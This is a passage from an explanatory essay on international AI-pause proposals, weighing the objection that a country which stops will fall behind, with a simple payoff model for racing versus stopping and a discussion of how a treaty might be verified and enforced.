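The usual objection to both approaches is that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. Lawler raised this objection to a pause in the United States, and Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

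Their reply is that nobody gains by winning a race to build something that kills everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the race a coordination problem. Whether that answers the objection depends on how likely each government thinks a disaster is, and on what it can check. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 20 to a country, falling behind costs it 20, and a disaster costs it 1,000. If its rival has stopped, racing is worth

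20 − 1,000 × P(disaster)

If its rival stops, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects to lose 80 by racing, so it would rather stop too. One that puts the chance at 1% expects to gain 10 by racing. The break-even point is 2%. But if the rival is racing anyway, and a second racer doesn't make disaster more likely, stopping leaves the government behind without reducing the risk. Even a government worried about disaster would then keep racing unless it could confirm that its rival had stopped.

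This is why so much of the treaty concerns chips, inspectors and whistleblowers. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. The threat of these responses would deter some cheating, but it would also risk war over a mistaken accusation. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home and telling the other side about major training runs. The 2023 commenter put the chance of a well-enforced worldwide pause at only 5 to 10%, and thought widespread compliance would probably take an accident as frightening as Hiroshima and COVID combined.

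The objection is stronger against a ban on agents than against limits on training. A government can look for a rival's large data centres by their size and power use, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a laboratory inside one is using 30,000 agents or none.
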